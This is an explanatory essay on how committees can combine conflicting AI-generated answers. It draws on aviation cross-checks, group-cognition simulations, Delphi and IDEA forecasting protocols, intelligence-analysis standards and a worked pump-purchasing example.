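This arrangement catches many slips, such as a misheard number or a badly placed bug. But the card, the spoken numbers and both sets of bugs all depend on one choice of weight, so if the pilot picked the wrong card, they could all match and still be wrong. The useful check is to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight shown on the fuel panel, usually a few inches above it. A committee's minutes, slides and spreadsheet may likewise repeat one AI-generated delivery date. Comparing them with each other would reveal only copying mistakes,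 so someone has to check the date against the source.

Hutchins also distinguishes a basic cross-check, in which a pilot says only that the bugs are set and checked, from a more complete one, in which the pilot also reads out the speeds. Reading them out makes it harder to answer from habit and gives the other pilot something to compare.

Shalizi thinks Hutchins's observations mostly confirm common sense and don't show that a group or a ship thinks. On this view, the chart is simply a tool the navigator uses. The practical advice doesn't depend on who is right, because a committee can trace where each figure came from without deciding whether the committee itself has a memory.

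### What happens when group members influence each other too early

*Cognition in the Wild* also includes a computer simulation of how groups interpret ambiguous evidence. Each simulated person is a small network of hypotheses, such as guesses about what another ship is doing. Compatible hypotheses strengthen each other, and conflicting ones weaken each other. As evidence arrives, the network settles on one coherent interpretation. The hypotheses in that interpretation then support one another so strongly that later contrary evidence has little effect, which is a simple form of confirmation bias.

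Hutchins then linked several networks so that a hypothesis active in one would strengthen the same hypothesis in the others. A setting called persuasiveness controlled how strong these links were. Without communication, networks that began with different expectations or saw different evidence often settled on different interpretations. Hutchins reports that with more persuasive communication, the networks moved in groups towards one of the available interpretations, reached it faster, and then responded only slightly to new evidence.

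Early communication is risky because each network passes on its initial interpretation before it has processed much evidence. The others then send that interpretation back strengthened, and it looks like confirmation. A group connected this way can be more biased than any of its members would be alone. If the networks form separate interpretations before they communicate, the group at least has more than one to consider.

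The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Hutchins asks whether people ever communicate richly enough to produce such an extreme result, and answers "Perhaps". Shalizi objects that the simulations add nothing to the book's argument. They do at least identify the conditions to test in people, namely how strongly and how early members influence each other. Hutchins also cites a 1982 study by Buckhout in which witnesses to a crime described the suspect together. The group descriptions were more complete than individual ones but contained significantly more wrong details.

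*Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes another simulation, by Glinton and colleagues, in which trust has a similar effect. Most members learned about a fact only from their neighbours, while a few also received readings from an unreliable sensor. When members trusted their neighbours too little, beliefs didn't spread. When they trusted them too much, a single neighbour could change a member's mind, and beliefs often spread through much of the group. At levels of trust in between, one more reading could occasionally change the whole group's belief, because many members were already close to changing their minds. A committee that suddenly becomes unanimous after one more AI answer may therefore have gained only a little evidence from it.

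Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes a 2018 experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer that tested different amounts of communication. Participants looked for the shortest route through a set of points. People who never saw each other's routes found the best solution more often than those who saw them constantly, but their average result was worse. Seeing the routes only at intervals gave the advantages of both. The committee's question is harder for a group than this puzzle, because nobody can measure on the day of the meeting whether "yes" is better than "no", whereas anyone can measure whether a new route is shorter.

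The timing of AI advice therefore matters as well as its quality. If the chair emails everyone an assistant's confident forecast before the meeting, all five members start from the same strong impression. They may then exchange reasons that the forecast suggested to them. Having members judge first avoids this, but a late answer is no use if they have already committed themselves publicly. Information that nobody could find without the AI may also need to come earlier. The chair could circulate the newly found documents at once and hold back the assistant's conclusion.

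Giving one person the final decision doesn't remove the problem. In another version of the simulation, one network had authority and received input from the others, which didn't communicate among themselves. Its conclusion followed the overall weight of that input and could change as the weight shifted. This arrangement keeps members from swaying each other, but a chair who uses it will still count the buyer's and the planner's copied answers twice.

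Different interpretations are wasted if the person in authority never hears them. Hutchins describes a ship collision in which someone on board had understood the situation correctly, but the person in command never heard that interpretation. The same could happen with the engineer's idle machines.

### Treating automation as a crew member

Shively and colleagues, who worked on crew training at NASA's Ames Research Center, propose extending crew resource management (CRM) to automated systems. They treat the machine as a teammate that should share information, explain its suggestions and accept correction. They present a design but don't test whether crews using it make better decisions.

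The first requirement is two-way communication. If a passenger falls ill, software might recommend the nearest airport when the pilot knows that another has a better hospital nearby. The pilot needs a way to tell the software this, and the software needs to show its confidence and its reasons. Shively and colleagues also want automation to evaluate options the pilot suggests and compare them with its own, which they note the automation of the time typically could not do. Current language models can readily discuss and compare options, so the harder task now is checking whether the comparison is sound.

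Shively and colleagues also suggest "working agreements", which set out in advance who does what and when the machine should alert people. For example, software could propose a new route only when it would reduce cost or risk by more than a set amount, rather than every time the wind changes. A committee might agree that its assistant will answer factual questions during the discussion, warn members if a document contradicts something one of them has said, and not recommend a decision until members have given their own views.

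The selective facilitator built by Córdova and colleagues and the diagnostic AI in *From Tool to Teammate* apply parts of this idea, but neither experiment tested CRM itself. A direct test would give crews or committees the same AI with and without a working agreement, include some wrong advice, and measure how often they corrected it.

Calling an AI assistant a "teammate" can also mislead. A second pilot is useful as a monitor partly because that pilot can look at a different instrument. An assistant that has read only the buyer's briefing file can't check a separate source, even if it accepts correction. Shively and colleagues recognize that people and automation start with different information, and that the crew must know what the machine can and can't sense.

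Fear won't stop a machine from contradicting the captain, but the captain may still ignore it. Shively and colleagues ask what a machine's equivalent of a touch on the shoulder would be, and leave the question open. Making every warning louder would work poorly, since frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore the louder warnings too. Shively and colleagues expect human pilots to remain in command for the foreseeable future, so the crew still needs someone who will repeat a good warning and insist on it.

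### Can a committee work like a crew?

One objection to borrowing from aviation is that committees don't resemble crews. Two pilots who have never met can fly together because their airline has trained both in the same procedures. Each knows who is flying and who is monitoring, and a simulator shows them the results of a mistake within minutes. The purchasing committee's members have different professions and no common training. None of them has the job of monitoring, and they may wait months to learn whether they were right. The experiments on automation bias showed that even trained crews need more than a second person.

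Doctors and nurses often work in changing teams with a steep hierarchy, and hospitals have adapted crew resource management (CRM) training for them. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined studies from acute care. The training had large effects on knowledge and behaviour and a small effect on attitudes, but there wasn't enough evidence to show that patients did better. O'Dea and colleagues called for longer studies in several hospitals and specialties, with more precise measures of outcomes.

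A large 2010 study by Neily and colleagues did find a benefit for patients. It covered surgery in American veterans' hospitals, where team training included briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals with the training and by 7% in the 34 without it. The researchers did not assign the hospitals at random. The training also came with a year of coaching, so the result doesn't show what a single course would achieve.

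The medical evidence answers the objection about mixed professions better than the one about roles. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse each have a defined job, and they can see the patient's condition change during the operation. A committee would have to create roles, for instance by asking one member who hasn't used AI to track which claims still need checking. That person should have time for the task and the right to delay the vote, or they won't be able to do the job properly.

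Slow feedback is harder to fix, but the committee could practice on old orders, much as pilots use a simulator. Someone outside the group would choose a past order, remove the outcome, and give members the documents available at the time, along with two conflicting AI answers. One answer might leave out a letter about a foundry. The members would decide, learn that same afternoon what happened to the order, and see who had noticed the omission and whether that person had spoken up.

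## Structured procedures for recording and resolving disagreement

Organizations developed several ways of combining conflicting judgments long before AI assistants existed. Researchers have tested some of these methods on questions with known answers.

### Private estimates, discussion and revision

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and why some differ, and the experts then revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity helps keep the experts from giving an argument more weight because a senior person made it.

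The main drawback is time. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) adds that condensing everyone's comments can introduce the facilitator's own bias, and that conditions attached to answers tend to get lost. For example, "yes, if the foundry reopens" can be summarized as "yes".

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is shorter. Members research the question and estimate privately, see one another's estimates, discuss them once, and then privately estimate again. Someone averages the second estimates, so the members don't have to agree. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method performed well in forecasting geopolitical events.

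The test closest to the purchasing committee's problem comes from Australia's Department of Defence, which needed to know how many of a new type of aircraft it was likely to lose in service. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes how 20 experts completed both rounds of the protocol in 2017. The experts answered the questions that mattered for the purchase, along with calibration questions whose answers the organizers could check. For each question, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The researchers then rescaled the ranges so that they should contain the truth 90% of the time.

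The average expert's ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. Combining the experts' answers with equal weight raised the figure to 93%, partly because the combined ranges were about twice as wide. A wide range that usually contains the true value is a safer basis for a penalty clause than a narrow one that often misses it.

After the discussion, eight of the nine experts in the analysis captured between two and four more of the 14 right answers. The combined estimate hardly changed, since it had already captured 13. Discussion may not explain all of the improvement, because no comparison group revised its answers without discussion and the organizers had reworded some confusing questions between the rounds. During the discussion, one question turned out to have two equally valid readings, and the organizers split it in two.

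### Weighting by past accuracy

The Australian team also tried the Classical Model, which gives more weight to people who do well on the calibration questions. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that two scores determine each expert's weight. One measures how often the truth falls where the expert's ranges imply it should, and the other measures how informative those ranges are.

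In the first round, weighting narrowed the combined ranges, which still contained at least as many right answers. But Hemming and colleagues set the weights and tested them on the same 14 questions, which probably makes the method look better than it is. After the discussion, two of the four weighting schemes scored below a simple average. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the best way to combine judgments. A committee without a long record loses little by starting with equal weights.

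An organization should not weight members' judgments by seniority. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted which of the Australian experts did well, although the sample was small and the best performer had not supplied these details.

The test also shows that a track record can mislead when those being tested already know the answers. Eleven of the 20 experts had looked up, or already knew, at least one of the calibration answers, so the researchers had to exclude them from the analysis. An AI assistant tested on old orders could have the same advantage if the outcome appears in its files or training data. Predictions about orders still in progress make a fairer test.

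### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop people from looking only for evidence that supports a favourite explanation. An analyst using the method draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, rates how consistent each item is with each one, and adds up the inconsistencies for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the lowest total ranks as most likely.

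Counting only inconsistencies ignores supporting evidence. If five good pieces of evidence support "on time", one contradicts it, and none bears on "late", the grid ranks "late" higher.

The technique has done poorly in tests. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates to use it or to work without any set method. They judged whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The technique did not make their probabilities more logically consistent on any of several tests. The study could not measure accuracy.

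In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel summarize, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes. The four probabilities should have totalled 100%, but the average total was 154% for analysts working without the technique and 177% for those using it. Those using it were also slightly less accurate, though both differences could be due to chance. The technique helped analysts recognize which evidence was most informative, but this did not improve their probabilities. Rescaling each analyst's probabilities to total 100% and then averaging them across all 50 analysts helped far more, removing 61% of the error.

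In another experiment, users of the technique tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, especially when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The committee would therefore probably enter the buyer's and the planner's answers in separate rows of the grid and count them twice. These experiments tested people working alone, and a group that argued over the ratings might do better, but a committee has little reason to adopt the scoring. Listing the alternatives and asking which evidence would distinguish them is still useful without it.

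### Official rules for sources, dissent and AI

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for analysts in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how current they are, and separate information from assumptions and judgments. They must also consider alternatives and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their view. The directive gives words for likelihood fixed meanings, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". Under these rules, the planner's "I think they'll make it" might become "Delivery on time is likely, based on a summary that ends in October and on the assumption that production has continued since."

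The directive allows analysts to disagree, but significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, should reach the people who will use the analysis. Analysts who suspect bias can go to an ombuds, an independent official who handles complaints confidentially. The standards date from 2007, according to ODNI's page *IC Analytic Standards*, and a companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. Agencies must regularly review their reports against the standards, which encourages compliance. However, a well-sourced report with a clear dissent can still be wrong, and the existence of the rules is not evidence that judgments have improved.

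ODNI has since added rules for AI. Federal News Network reported that a standard for citing public and commercial information was signed in December 2024, and MeriTalk noted that it covers AI-generated reports and services. The following month, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, required agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI's findings, and they remain accountable for the decision. Agencies must also keep data traceable from AI inputs to outputs as far as practicable.

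Almost none of Directive 505 applies to AI that is free to the public, as long as the agency hasn't modified it and uses it lawfully. A company that copied this exemption would miss a planner's use of a free chatbot.

The US Geological Survey offers its scientists sample disclosure statements for different uses of AI, from correcting grammar to analysing data. The grammar example names the tool and its version, describes the task, and states that the authors reviewed and approved all the AI's suggestions. The details about the tool and task are worth copying, but authors can easily paste in the statement about review without having done the review.

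### AI on the panel

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the people in a Delphi study with five copies of one AI model, each instructed to act as a different kind of expert. They tested the panels by having them predict how often AI agents succeeded at computer-security tasks. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed the true success rates by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for assuming that an agent would match the average of the others. The ranges that panellists gave were less reliable and contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

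These predictions came from a single round, so they show that the models estimate well but don't show whether exchanging reasons and revising improves their estimates. Kohli also found that rewording prompts did almost nothing to make models' errors more independent, so five personas on one model may provide little more evidence than a single source.

An AI panel's estimates of ransomware risk differed systematically from those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasons and found an ambiguity in the question. After they clarified it, the estimates became consistent. Averaging the two panels' estimates would have hidden the ambiguity.

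Giving an AI model a structured technique can help or hurt. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models propose explanations for 988 unresolved cases, such as accidents and server failures, with and without a choice of 12 techniques that included competing hypotheses. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 365 points apart. The ratings reflected the quality of the explanations as judged by another AI, not whether they were true. In one observed failure, a model narrowed its list of explanations too far, which the techniques are meant to prevent.

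*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants were interested in AI stand-ins for experts but worried that too little evidence supported their use. It recommends using these stand-ins only within a structured process like Delphi. A purchasing committee following this recommendation would treat an AI panel's estimate as one more AI-generated claim with its own record of sources.

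### Asking a third AI to decide

A third assistant can break the tie when two disagree, but it is much less reliable if the assistants' errors are correlated. Suppose all three are right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the third picks the right side in 90% of conflicts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 because some orders are harder than others for all three, a disagreement between the first two is a sign of a hard order, and the third picks the right side only 67% of the time.

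That is better than tossing a coin, and good enough for a cheap order that the company can cancel. For the pumps, it leaves a one-in-three chance of choosing the wrong answer and gives the impression that the committee has settled the matter.

An AI judge also performs better in some subjects than in others. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely their AI judge's ranking of the models matched human experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The agreement was 0.97 in financial analysis but 0.53 in biomedical science. A single verdict is less dependable than these rankings, which were built from many comparisons. The researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, to offset any preference for the answer shown first. A committee that consults a third AI should do the same and disregard any verdict that changes with the order.

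The chair should also avoid arguing with the third AI, because a model that reaches a correct conclusion may abandon it under pressure. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the ability to reach a correct conclusion from the ability to keep it under pressure, and warns that choosing a model by its capability scores may select against the ability to keep it. A standing rule that the third AI always decides would be justified only if the AI had a narrow scope and had been tested extensively, as an aircraft's collision-avoidance system has.

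When two AI answers conflict, a third AI is more useful for listing where they differ and which documents each relies on than for choosing between them. Group members can check that list against the documents themselves. If the third AI has newer records than the others, someone should read them, because they could settle the conflict.

### The purchasing committee follows a procedure

Before anyone presents an answer, the committee agrees that the chair will decide and that the question is whether all the pumps will reach the plant by 1 March. Each member privately writes down a probability and the main reason for it. The buyer puts it at 85%, the planner at 80%, the chair at 60%, the engineer at 30% and the finance officer at 25%, for an average of 56%. Three of them have already consulted AI, so only the engineer's and the chair's estimates are uninfluenced by it. On the next order, everyone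 should write down an estimate before consulting AI.

Each AI claim then gets a short provenance entry, which includes the assistant's version, the latest date in the documents and what anyone has checked. Members make similar entries for their other sources so that AI users aren't singled out. The entries show that the buyer and the planner used the same model and file. The chair groups their claims as one source and counts their two estimates as one, which lowers the average to 49%.

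The committee next looks for the exact point of conflict. The buyer's file ends with a delivery on 28 October, while the finance officer's documents include a November notice about the foundry. The assistants don't disagree about the supplier's record up to October, so the committee needs to know whether the supplier has shipped anything since losing the foundry. *GroundWork* (2026) presents software for this kind of comparison. An analyst sets out two competing judgments and evaluates both against a collection of documents.

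The chair asks for the supplier's shipping records and has the engineer confirm them with the haulage company. No pumps have left the plant since 18 November. Members discuss this and privately estimate again. The buyer now says 40%, the planner 35%, the chair 20%, and the engineer and finance officer 15% each. The average is 22%, with the buyer and the planner still counted as one.

The chair orders from the second supplier. The buyer still expects the first supplier to find another foundry in time, so the minutes record this view and a way to test it, which is whether the first supplier ships before 15 January. If it does, the committee will have evidence about both the supplier and the buyer's judgment.

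| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private first estimates | Tested only without AI | Hemming and colleagues combined separate estimates successfully. With AI, a trial of individual clinicians found no clear benefit from answering first. |
| Provenance entry | Tested with AI, in part | Radiologists corrected more errors when they knew who had read first, but they didn't have a full entry. |
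| Grouping claims from the same model and file | Inferred | Probability theory and measurements of shared errors support it. |
| Finding the exact conflict | Inferred | *GroundWork* relies on worked scenarios and expert feedback, not a test of accuracy. |
| Checking outside the AI systems | Tested with AI, weakly | In Databox's survey, people who recalculated from source found more errors, but they chose their own method. |
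| Private second estimate | Tested only without AI | Most of the Australian experts improved after discussion. |
| Named decider | Inferred | Screening programmes use arbitrators with AI, but the studies didn't compare this with having no arbitrator. |
| Recorded dissent | Inferred | ODNI requires analysts to report significant differences, without evidence that this improves accuracy. |

The whole sequence is also inferred. A company could test it by alternating between this procedure and its usual meetings on comparable orders, then scoring both against the delivery dates.

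### Costs, and when to accept them

The committee's version might take half a day of meetings and a day of waiting for records. The Australian version gave experts two and a half weeks to answer the first questions, followed by a two-day workshop. The organizers invited 113 people. Only 23 agreed to take part, and three of them later withdrew because of urgent work. Writing good calibration questions also took considerable effort. Directive 203 allows analysts to adapt the standards to a report's purpose and deadline. A committee needs the same freedom, or members will start settling orders before the meeting to avoid the forms.

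Checks can also become routine. A member who fills in an entry every week will soon reuse a standard sentence. Requiring a specific finding in each entry should help, and the chair could open one cited source at random at each meeting. Neither safeguard has been tested directly.

Whether the procedure is worth its cost depends on how much a mistake would cost, how much of that the company could recover by changing course later, and how likely the procedure is to prevent the mistake. As a rule, use it when

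p × L × (1 − v) > C

Here L is the loss from a wrong decision, v is the share of that loss the company could recover by reversing the decision, and C is the cost of the procedure, including delay. The term p is the chance that the procedure turns a wrong decision into a right one, minus the chance that it turns a right one into a wrong one.

If late pumps would cost $100,000 in lost production, an emergency order could recover a fifth of that, and p is 25%, the procedure is worth up to $20,000. If it costs $1,500 in staff time and delay, it is worth using even if the committee's guess at p is ten times too high. A three-month Delphi study would be harder to justify. For office chairs that the company can return, v is close to 1, so the buyer should choose some without using the procedure.

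The committee should start with the easiest useful check. If one phone call would settle whether the supplier is still shipping, someone should make it before the committee fills in any forms. If no check could be finished in time, the money for checking is better spent on a backup order.

Conflict is a good reason to expect a high p, but the committee shouldn't check claims only when they conflict. If the finance officer had been ill, the committee would have heard only two matching answers. For decisions that are expensive and hard to reverse, the committee should fill in the provenance entries and make at least one outside check even when everyone agrees.
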